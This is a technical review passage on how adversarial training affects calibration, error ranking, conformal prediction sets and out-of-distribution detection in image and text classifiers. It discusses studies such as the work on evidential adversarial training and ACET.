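Poor calibration can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They took a network that labels film reviews positive or negative and divided its logits by a very small temperature. This pushed its confidence close to 100% on nearly every review without changing its answers or its true robustness. Yet its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20% to 59%.

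The attack had become worse at finding adversarial examples. Such attacks look for small changes that lower the network's confidence in the right answer. If almost every change leaves that confidence near 100%, or almost exactly at 50% in a two-class network, the search has little to guide it. The double softmax that Feng and colleagues found in earlier code weakened attacks in a similar way.

The remedy is to search for adversarial examples on a copy of the network with a more sensible temperature, then test them on the original. The table shows the results for the same attack.

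| Classifier | Confidence on clean reviews | Accuracy under attack | After recalibrating the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 20.4% | – |
| Same network, confidence raised | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Same network, confidence lowered | 50.0% | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
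| Standard adversarial training | 97.6% | 26.7% | – |

DDi adversarial training, a method from image classification, seemed to triple accuracy under attack, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after recalibration. Raina and colleagues traced the models' extreme confidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding this step to ordinary training produced much the same illusory gain. Standard adversarial training without the step gave a smaller gain, but the resulting models were about as confident as ordinarily trained ones, so this gain is more likely to be real.

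Fitting the temperature to held-out data in the usual way was enough for over-confident networks. For the under-confident network, this left accuracy under attack at 27.6%, so Raina and colleagues had to choose the temperature that made the attack most successful. They recommend checking temperatures in every robustness evaluation.

They also used temperature to achieve a real gain in robustness. Training at a temperature of 200 brings the class probabilities closer together, so the network needs larger gaps between its logits to fit the labels. With normalised gradients, this raised accuracy under the same attack from 21.4% to 31.5%, measured after recalibration, and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. At the normal temperature of 1, though, such widely separated logits would give extreme confidence, so a network can become more robust while its raw confidence becomes less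 accurate.

The under-confidence of most robust image networks is unlikely to create the same illusion of robustness. *RobustBench* measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, one of which uses a loss that stays the same when all logits are multiplied by a constant. A badly chosen temperature therefore can't prevent AutoAttack from finding adversarial examples, except through numerical problems at extreme values.

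## Does uncertainty still separate right from wrong answers under attack?

Temperature scaling can correct much of the under-confidence of robust networks, but it can't fix uncertainty scores that don't rank wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Ranking under attack is therefore a stricter test than calibration.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt ran this test on six adversarial training methods in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026). They used each method to train networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two architectures, four kinds of data augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as blanking out a patch) and three random seeds. The methods include standard adversarial training; TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked copies of an image; and IKL-AT, a 2024 method that measures those differences differently.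 Some versions add adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

Each network gets two scores, accuracy and AUGRC, both averaged over clean images and images attacked by AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. AUGRC is the metric for accepted errors that Traub and colleagues proposed, given here as a percentage, where lower is better. The benchmark includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it can show which kind of adversarial training ranks errors best, but not whether adversarial training improves ranking.

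### Accuracy and ranking in one score

On CIFAR-10 with the larger architecture, IKL-AT had higher average accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.90% versus 68.05%) but worse AUGRC (8.00 versus 7.85). Sournac and colleagues conclude that a method can gain robust accuracy while its uncertainty estimates get worse at ranking errors under attack.

The main results of Sournac and colleagues support a narrower claim. Averaged over the four augmentations, IKL-AT has a lower (better) AUGRC than standard adversarial training under attack, at 11.83 versus 12.53, but a higher one on clean images, at 4.16 versus 3.17. With the basic augmentation, IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have the lowest AUGRC under attack of the six methods, at 11.27 and 11.26, although Sournac and colleagues call them comparatively weak on this measure.

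AUGRC is a poor guide to ranking under attack because it also depends on accuracy. Traub and colleagues give the exact relation, where a is the accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

If the ranking were perfect, only the last term would remain. For standard adversarial training with the basic augmentation, accuracy under attack is 51.6% and AUROC is 97.5%, so this term accounts for 11.7 of the total of 12.32. On clean images it accounts for only 1.1 of 2.79. Under attack, AUGRC therefore mostly reflects accuracy, while on clean images it mostly reflects ranking.

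AUROC better isolates how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. The table gives averages over the four augmentations for the larger CIFAR-10 networks. PGD is a 20-step gradient search like the one used in adversarial training. The last row shows a new method that Sournac and colleagues propose.

| Method | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
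| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 75.7% |
| Standard with AWP | 52.8% | 83.0% | 95.4% | 75.1% |
| TRADES | 51.7% | 80.2% | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| TRADES with AWP | 55.1% | 79.6% | 93.3% | 77.1% |
| IKL-AT | 55.8% | 78.7% | 91.6% | 76.1% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 76.9% |
| EV-AT (new) | 55.9% | 84.1% | 96.5% | 79.2% |

Error ranking on clean images is best with standard adversarial training and worst with IKL-AT. IKL-AT has a lower clean AUROC than standard adversarial training in all 16 combinations of dataset, architecture and augmentation, which is the benchmark's strongest evidence that robust accuracy and ranking can move in opposite directions. IKL-AT also ranks errors worse under AutoAttack, so Sournac and colleagues are partly right about attacked images, but its gain in accuracy on those images outweighs the loss in ranking. The training objective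 may not be the only cause, because the IKL-AT networks were also trained with AWP and a different learning-rate schedule.

The trade-off in AUGRC doesn't hold on CIFAR-100, where IKL-AT had higher accuracy and a lower AUGRC than standard adversarial training with every augmentation and both architectures. Networks make many more errors on this dataset, so accuracy has more influence on AUGRC.

### AutoAttack and PGD disagree

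Compared with clean images, every method in the table ranks errors better under AutoAttack and worse under PGD. AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than PGD but harms selective classification less. For standard adversarial training, AUGRC (lower is better) is 12.5 under AutoAttack and 15.5 under PGD.

This is probably because AutoAttack, in its standard implementation, leaves an image unaltered if it can't change the answer, so the right answers keep the high confidence of clean images. PGD alters every image, which lowers confidence in the answers that stay right. It also keeps increasing the loss after an answer has flipped, which raises the network's confidence in the wrong class.

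*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* found an AUROC of about 96% for robust networks under a gradient attack, which may be partly due to the same effect. If an attacker alters every input, the PGD figures are probably the better guide. Those AUROCs of 75% to 79% suggest that the uncertainty of adversarially trained models is useful but mediocre for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### How many answers survive a 5% error limit

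A user may care more about how many inputs the network can answer at an acceptable error rate than about the whole ranking. Sournac and colleagues computed this for three strong baselines under AutoAttack, using networks trained with AugMix augmentation. When errors were limited to 5% of the answers given, TRADES with AWP could answer 26% of inputs, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%.

They take this as a sign that uncertainty "no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions" under attack. That claim is too strong, since the three networks have AUROCs between 91% and 93% in this test. Out of 10,000 attacked images, IKL-AT gets 5,538 right and 4,462 wrong. If it answers 2,300 of them with a 5% error rate, it accepts 115 wrong answers and 2,185 right ones. The threshold rejects 97% of the wrong answers, but also 61% of the right ones.

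The low coverage is partly due to the number of errors. Even with a perfect ranking, IKL-AT could answer only 58% of the images, because every further answer would be wrong. The large gap between that limit and its actual coverage of 23% is due to ranking. A small share of confident errors is enough to use up the 5% error allowance.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which makes stable uncertainty part of the training objective. An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The network produces non-negative evidence for each class c, and adding 1 to it gives the parameter $\alpha_c$. The parameters sum to the strength S, and the mean predicted probability of class c is $\alpha_c/S$.

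With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) make every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible, representing complete ignorance. Parameters of (100, 100) put nearly all the weight close to one half, as for a coin known to be fair. The mean prediction is one half in both cases, but S is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second. A single network can in principle express this distinction, which otherwise requires an ensemble.

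EV-AT works with the logarithms of the parameters, $\eta = \ln \alpha$. If η′ denotes their values on an attacked copy of the image, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta')\big]$$

The first term rewards the right label on clean images and penalises evidence for wrong classes. The second, weighted by β, penalises the difference D between the clean and attacked outputs. The attacker searches for the perturbation that maximises D rather than the classification loss.

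Sournac and colleagues justify the logarithms with a short lemma. If an attack moves no log-parameter by more than ρ, then

$$e^{-\rho} \le \frac{S'}{S} \le e^{\rho} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-2\rho} \le \frac{\bar\pi'_c}{\bar\pi_c} \le e^{2\rho}$$

where $\bar\pi_c$ is the mean prediction for class c and the primes mark values under attack. With ρ = 0.1, the strength can rise by at most about 11% and a class probability by at most about 22%.

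This also limits how confident the model can be in an error that the attack causes. Before the attack, the right class has at least as much probability as the wrong one. The attack can change the ratio between the two by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$, or 1.22, so the wrong class can end up with at most 1.22/2.22 = 55% of the probability.

The lemma doesn't cover images that the network gets wrong without an attack, because a stable prediction can still be confidently wrong. Training also doesn't guarantee any particular ρ on new images, since it only reduces the differences that the search finds during training.

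### Where the improvement comes from

Averaged over the augmentations, EV-AT reached an average accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52 (lower is better), compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the best baseline, TRADES with AWP. EV-AT takes about a third less time per training pass than that baseline and needs only one network at prediction time.

Most of EV-AT's AUGRC advantage over standard adversarial training comes from its higher accuracy. If standard adversarial training kept its own AUROCs but had EV-AT's accuracy, Traub and colleagues' formula would give it an AUGRC of about 6.4, slightly better than EV-AT's actual score. EV-AT ranks errors clearly better than IKL-AT, which is about as accurate under attack. It also ranks errors best under PGD, which is more impressive because the other methods are weak there.

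EV-AT's advantage doesn't extend to every setting. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller architecture, standard adversarial training had a lower (better) AUGRC than EV-AT with two of the four augmentations. On CIFAR-100 with the larger architecture and basic augmentation, IKL-AT had better accuracy and AUGRC than EV-AT.

Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using the larger CIFAR-10 network with AugMix:

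| Version | Average accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 71.51% | 6.67 | 83.6% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary loss on clean images | 69.56% | 7.88 | 79.9% | 93.1% |
| No AWP | 68.46% | 8.21 | 83.8% | 95.1% |
| No alignment term | 20.11% | 37.67 | 67.5% | 90.6% |
| Aligning the mean predictions | 64.64% | 10.43 | 88.4% | 99.3% |
| Attacker maximises ordinary loss | 71.26% | 6.38 | 86.9% | 98.4% |

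Replacing the evidential loss with the ordinary one lowers both AUROCs, so the evidential loss seems to help ranking. AWP mostly helps accuracy. The special attacker appears unnecessary, because an attacker that maximises the ordinary loss gives a better ranking and a lower AUGRC at almost the same accuracy.

Aligning the mean predictions instead of the log-parameters gives the best AUROC in the table but one of the worst AUGRCs, because robust accuracy falls to 37.6%. This result also shows that AUROC depends partly on accuracy. When an attack flips most answers, the ones that stay right are probably for the easiest images, which are simple to tell apart from errors.

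### Does the network learn what it doesn't know?

If S measured epistemic uncertainty, it should be small for unfamiliar inputs and grow as the network sees more examples like them. Theoretical work by Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, casts doubt on this. They found that training may fail to identify the right distribution, and concluded that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative, not absolute. It may rank inputs sensibly without measuring how much knowledge the network lacks.

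One cause is that a common evidential loss penalises spread in the predicted Dirichlet distribution, even when the network has seen little data. Suppose a label is equally likely to be A or B. The Dirichlet distribution (1, 1) has an expected logarithmic loss of 1 nat, while a distribution concentrated entirely at a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. The concentrated distribution has the lower loss whether the network has seen ten examples or ten million. Another version of the loss averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm and gives 0.693 in both cases, so it doesn't reward spread either. Sournac and colleagues give the second version in their formula but name the first in their list of training settings. The penalty on evidence for wrong classes can keep S from growing without limit, but S then depends partly on the strength the researcher chooses for that penalty.

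*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, accepts the criticism and treats the method as a useful heuristic. The model relies on early stopping and a reward for entropy to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) also criticizes evidential learning, but it reports errors in some of the earlier proofs, so parts of the theoretical case against the method are weaker than others.

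Sournac and colleagues acknowledge these doubts and reply that evidential uncertainty often ranks inputs well in practice. That may be enough for selective classification. But their rejection score is the entropy of the mean prediction, which ignores S and so gives (1, 1) and (100, 100) the same uncertainty. A good ranking by this score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned its epistemic uncertainty.

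Their main results also seem to use a different score for EV-AT, because its figures change in a check that applies predictive entropy to every method. In that check, EV-AT still beat TRADES with AWP in one group of networks, but its AUGRC advantage, averaged over clean images and a 100-step PGD attack, fell from 0.78 to 0.50.

### Prediction sets instead of thresholds

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of rejecting answers. A user chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the right label that often. An uncertain network needs larger sets, so the average set size measures how useful its uncertainty is.

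A simple version scores each of 99 held-out images by 1 minus the probability the network gives the right label, and takes the 90th-smallest score as a limit. If that limit is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A prediction of 50% cat, 30% dog, 10% deer and 10% frog becomes the set {cat, dog}. The guarantee holds on average over images, not for each image, even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated.

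Conformal prediction requires the new images to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. An attack breaks this condition. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the prediction sets may then no longer contain the right label often enough, or they may keep their coverage but become too large to be useful.

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested three conformal methods on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks and concluded that adversarial training is necessary under attack. It then compared standard adversarial training with two variants, TRADES and MART, under AutoAttack. The variants gave higher accuracy but often larger prediction sets.

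A more accurate network can need larger prediction sets, because accuracy depends only on the top label. Suppose one network ranks the right label first half the time and second the other half, so a set of two labels always contains it. Another network ranks the right label first 55% of the time but needs sets of five labels to reach 90% coverage. The second network is more accurate, but its larger sets make it much less useful for conformal prediction.

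Under-confidence alone does not fully explain larger sets, because the method computes its limit from the network's own scores on held-out images. In a two-class task with the simple score above, changing the temperature does not change any of the sets. With more classes, temperature can matter, but a larger set is also a sign that the network separates the right label less clearly from the other labels.

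*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* says the 2024 work shows that adversarial training enlarges prediction sets even on clean images. The comparison with TRADES and MART can't show this, because all three methods are forms of adversarial training. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that if adversarial training raises accuracy under attack, it also gives smaller expected sets on attacked images than ordinary training does. The argument compares upper bounds on set size, which is weaker than comparing the sizes themselves. The two results are compatible, since adversarial training could shrink sets under attack relative to ordinary training while its more accurate variants enlarge them again.

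If the usual objectives don't produce small prediction sets, a model can be trained directly to produce them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains on perturbations from an attack designed for conformal prediction, using a loss that rewards including the right label, excluding the others and keeping the average set small.

Other researchers restore the coverage guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, bound how far an attack can move the scores and build sets that keep their coverage in the worst case, including when someone has tampered with the held-out data. Such guarantees can make the sets too large to be useful. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that an earlier method returned every possible label. Their own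 methods made the sets up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet, but even the largest ImageNet reduction leaves about 59 of the 1,000 labels for each photograph.

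## Does robust training change epistemic uncertainty at all?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the outputs of single networks, which can show that adversarial training lowers confidence but not whether the lower confidence reflects missing knowledge. Few researchers have measured disagreement between robust networks, and the study that comes closest to a direct test did not vary the amount of training data. The available theory and experiments suggest that adversarial training does not consistently improve estimates of epistemic uncertainty and could even hide some of that uncertainty.

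### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from the training data in almost every direction. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region.

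The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, the logit of class k is $\alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. Let k* be the class whose logit rises fastest. The network's confidence is then

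$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x\;-\;(a_{k^*}-a_k)}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so confidence approaches 100%, except in directions where two classes tie for the fastest rise. Such directions are a negligible share of the total unless two classes have identical constants $v_k$ in some region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

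The proof doesn't depend on how the network's weights were set, so it applies to adversarially trained networks too. Adversarial training can only change how far away the high confidence begins, and the same is true of temperature scaling. Suppose the logits of a two-class network start equal and the gap between them grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Confidence reaches 99% when the gap is 4.6, after about 9 units. If adversarial training halved the growth rate, this would take about 18 units.

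Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To see whether the problem still occurs within that limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, about 99% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. They didn't run this test on networks with standard adversarial training, but the loss used in that training doesn't directly constrain confidence on images this far outside the ε-balls.

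The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also considered a classifier that adds up bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every function is close to zero, so the classifier gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem constrains ensembles less. Each member becomes certain far from the data, but members may choose different classes. As each member's entropy approaches zero, the ensemble's mutual information approaches the entropy of the members' votes. With five members, a unanimous vote gives 0 nats and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. For epistemic uncertainty, it therefore matters whether adversarial training makes the members more likely to agree.

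### Smoothness against sensitivity

A small linear model shows how adversarial training could produce such agreement. Suppose each input has two measurements, and the second is 0 in every training example, like the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black. The model's logit gap between class A and class B is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Because $w_2$ has no effect on any training prediction, ordinary training never changes it, and each ensemble member keeps its random initial value.

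Say two members both learn $w_1=1$ but start with $w_2=0.1$ and $w_2=-0.1$. For the input (3, 50), their logit gaps are 8 and −2, so they give class A probabilities of 99.97% and 12%. The mutual information is 0.50 nats. A high value is appropriate because the training examples contain no information about what the second measurement means.

In adversarial training, the attacker can change both measurements by up to ε. If m is the lead of the right class on the unaltered input, the worst-case loss is

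$$\ln\!\Big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)}\Big)$$

The second weight has no effect on m, so it can only raise this loss, and training pushes it to zero in both members. If $w_1$ stays at 1, both members now give class A a probability of 95% at (3, 50), and the mutual information is 0. Both ignore the second measurement, although the training data contain no evidence that it is irrelevant. Training made them insensitive to changes smaller than ε, and because they are linear, they are also insensitive to a change of 50.

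A neural network doesn't have to extrapolate in this way, because it can be flat inside the ε-balls and vary outside them. But the example illustrates a real tension. Robustness requires outputs that change little when the input changes, while epistemic uncertainty requires some reaction to features that the training data lack. One can express both requirements as limits on the distance between the network's internal features h for two inputs:

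$$a\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; b\,\|x-x'\|$$

Robustness favours a small b, but sensitivity requires a to be greater than zero. If a is zero, a familiar and an unfamiliar input can have identical features, so any score computed from those features will be the same for both. Researchers call this feature collapse.

The two requirements are compatible as long as b is at least as large as a. A house number differs from a photograph of a cat by many times the usual perturbation budget, so even a network whose output changes slowly with its input can respond very differently to the two. The conflict is sharper when the unfamiliar feature is faint. If a new hospital scanner adds a texture of 2/255 to every image, a network trained with a budget of 8/255 has learned to ignore changes of that size. This is desirable if the texture is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but not if it is a sign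 that the scanner also distorts how the tissue looks.

The disagreement of the ordinary ensemble in the example isn't fully trustworthy either, because it depends on the starting weights. With starting values of 0.01 and −0.01, the two members would give class A 97.1% and 92.4%, and their mutual information would be close to zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a similar result for ensembles that fit one fixed dataset exactly. In directions the data leave undetermined, disagreement is just the random variation in starting weights. If α is the scale of those weights and τ is the standard deviation a Bayesian would assign them before seeing data, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is a hundredth of the correct value.

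*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It retrains networks on resampled data and separates the uncertainty due to the choice of data from that due to randomness in training. Deep ensembles capture only the part due to training, but this appeared to be the larger part. The conflict with *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* is limited, because that paper analyses extreme cases and places practical ensembles between them. Ensemble disagreement is probably informative, but adversarial training could change it by altering optimisation rather than what the networks have learned.

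### Robust networks on unfamiliar images

Ledda and colleagues tested six robust CIFAR-10 networks on MNIST digits and on photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes not in CIFAR-10. In each test, they mixed 800 unfamiliar images with 8,000 familiar ones and ranked them by the entropy of the network's prediction. All six networks had an AUROC between 82% and 84% on the new classes, but the range on the digits was 60% to 94%.

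Five of the six networks were worse at recognising digits as unfamiliar than they were with photographs of new classes. This is strange, because the photographs look much more like the training data. Ledda and colleagues suggest that this is because entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, whereas digits are a clear case of epistemic uncertainty. That may be part of the reason, but all six networks used the same measure, so it can't explain why one of them reached 94%.

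They then attacked the unfamiliar images to lower their entropy, with a budget of 8/255. On the new classes, the AUROC fell to between 64% and 68% for five networks and to 35% for the sixth, which had been the best on both tests before the attack. That network classifies about 64% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust classification did not guarantee robust uncertainty. The attack did less damage on the digits, where the six networks' AUROCs ranged from 54% to 91%.

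These results don't show what adversarial training contributed, because the comparison includes no network trained without it. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 and got an AUROC of 85.6%, slightly above the six robust networks, but they used all CIFAR-100 classes, a different architecture, and confidence instead of entropy.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides a much better control. It compares 56 ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, including a series whose adversarial training budget increases from zero. The unfamiliar images came from eight datasets, from photographs of plants and animals to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ budgets.

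| Training budget | Accuracy | ECE | Out-of-distribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 3.5% | 89% |
| 0.5/255 | 74% | 1.2% | 87% |
| 1/255 | 72% | 2.8% | 86% |
| 2/255 | 69% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 4/255 | 64% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 55% | 13.3% | 71% |

Larger budgets made unfamiliar images steadily harder to detect. The ℓ2 networks followed the same pattern, with the AUROC changing little up to a budget of 0.5 and falling to about 74% at 5. Adversarial training did not raise the AUROC above the control's at any budget in either series.

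Calibration, by contrast, improved at the smallest ℓ∞ budget, which cut the ECE by about two thirds. Only larger budgets made the ECE worse than the control's. So at some budgets, adversarial training makes a network better calibrated on familiar photographs but slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar ones.

Lower accuracy may explain some of the decline at large budgets. Across all 56 networks, confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an average AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified familiar ones with an average of only 68%. If those two figures stayed fixed, a fall in accuracy from 76% to 55% would lower the overall AUROC by about 5 percentage points. The overall AUROC actually fell by 18 points, so lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

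Krumpl and colleagues point out that adversarial training also compresses the gaps between logits. They tried 21 ways of scoring how unfamiliar an image is. Among the less accurate networks, most of them adversarially trained, scores based on confidence degraded much more than scores based on distances between internal features. Complete feature collapse would have ruined both kinds of score, so this suggests that robust networks still represent much of what is unfamiliar about an image, even when their class probabilities no longer reflect it.

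CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels, has the same drawback as adversarial training. A network trained with it reached 79% accuracy but an AUROC of only 80%. Evidently, a training method can improve one aspect of reliability while changing the outputs that detectors depend on.

Although these are all single networks, the results contradict the hope that robustness to small changes would carry over to recognising new kinds of input. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) gives a reason: adversarial training improves resilience within the training distribution but never includes inputs from outside it.

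### Disagreement between robust networks

Schut and colleagues (2021) combined adversarial training with an ensemble in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They wanted to generate counterfactual explanations, which are small, realistic changes to an input that would change the classifier's answer, and they needed uncertainty estimates to tell realistic changes from unrealistic ones. To check the estimates, they compared predictive entropy on breast tumour measurements with that on random numbers. The entropy of a single ordinary network didn't distinguish the two, but the entropy of an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained networks separated them clearly.

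This comparison introduced adversarial training and averaging over 50 networks at the same time, so either or both could have caused the improvement. Predictive entropy also can't show whether the 50 networks disagreed about the random numbers.

In another experiment, on MNIST, Schut and colleagues varied adversarial training and ensemble size separately. Adversarial training made the explanations more realistic, and so did adding networks, up to about ten. But realism is only an indirect sign of good uncertainty. Schut and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could also improve realism by making networks rely less on noise, so that following their gradients produces changes that make more sense to people.

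Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*. They trained ensembles of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout, ran each image through each network ten times, and computed mutual information from the resulting 50 predictions. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, using perturbation budgets of up to 0.02, or about 5/255.

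The paper's metric covers only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of familiar images as unfamiliar. It is rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The last column of the table shows the paper's own method, which attacks uncertainty instead of the predicted label.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, dropout off | Attacks on uncertainty |
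|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | Noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| House numbers | Noise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
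| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope (objects) | 0.53 | 0.52 | – | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | – | 0.91 |

Standard adversarial training did better than ordinary training in five of the ten tests, worse in four and equally well in one. It averaged 0.773, against 0.770 for ordinary training, so there was practically no overall effect. But it did worse in all three tests that compare one set of colour images with another, by between 0.01 and 0.08. The adversarial training was one-step, which is weaker than the usual iterative kind, so a stronger version could have a larger effect in either direction.

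Switching dropout off turns the adversarially trained networks into a plain deep ensemble, and detection then falls to near chance in most tests. Everett and colleagues attribute this to using only five settings of the weights, which is a crude way to represent all plausible models. But adversarial training may also have made the five networks too similar, as in the two-measurement example. They didn't report mutual information for an ordinary ensemble with dropout off, so we can't use the table to distinguish these explanations.

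All the ImageNet networks also started from the same pre-trained weights. Much of the disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from different starting points, so sharing one may have contributed to the near-chance results on Adaptiope for both kinds of training.

### Training on unfamiliar inputs

If adversarial training fails because it never includes unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to add some. Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, which trains a network on ordinary photographs and noise images. Around each noise image, it searches for the point where the network is most confident, then trains the network to give every class the same probability there. Adversarial training uses the same search, but starts from photographs and looks for a wrong label.

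In networks trained on CIFAR-10, ACET reduced average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26% and raised the AUROC from 85% to 98%, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. It changed almost nothing on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show new classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Average confidence on these was 76% with and without ACET.

Without the search, training on the same noise images lowered confidence on noise to the minimum of 10%, but small adversarial changes to the noise brought it back to 98%. With ACET, confidence stayed at 11% under the same attack. The theorem still applies to ACET networks, which also reached 99.9% confidence when Hein and colleagues scaled the noise up far enough. For CIFAR-10, the typical scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45 with ACET.

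Later methods use real photographs as examples of unfamiliar images. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) argue in *HALO* that a network needs training against attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar images to detect unfamiliar ones reliably. Their method does both and adds a term for accuracy on clean images. Its AUROC was about 3 percentage points higher than the next best method's on clean images and about 7 points higher under attack.

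Such methods are useful, but they use extra training data to teach a network what unfamiliar images look like. Low confidence on those images is therefore weak evidence that the network will also have low confidence on unfamiliar images that the extra data did not cover.

### Adversarial search for ignorance

The method in the last column of Everett and colleagues' table needs no unfamiliar images. For each training image, it makes a one-step perturbation that lowers the ensemble's mutual information U:

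$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x)\big)$$

It then adds a term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$5\left(\frac{U(x')-U(x)}{\ln K}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\right)^2$$

K is the number of classes, and ln K is the maximum possible mutual information. The method draws ε at random between 0 and 0.02 for each batch. The loss is lowest when mutual information rises in proportion to perturbation size. This trains the ensemble to disagree more as inputs move away from the training images, even in directions where its disagreement would otherwise fall.

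Robust training improved detection in eight of the ten tests, often by a lot. For networks trained on MNIST, the detection score on images of clothing rose from 0.62 to 0.92. Among the tests on photographs, the only exception was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where ordinary training scored 0.75 and robust training scored 0.68. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on ImageNet, and no more than 2% on the other datasets.

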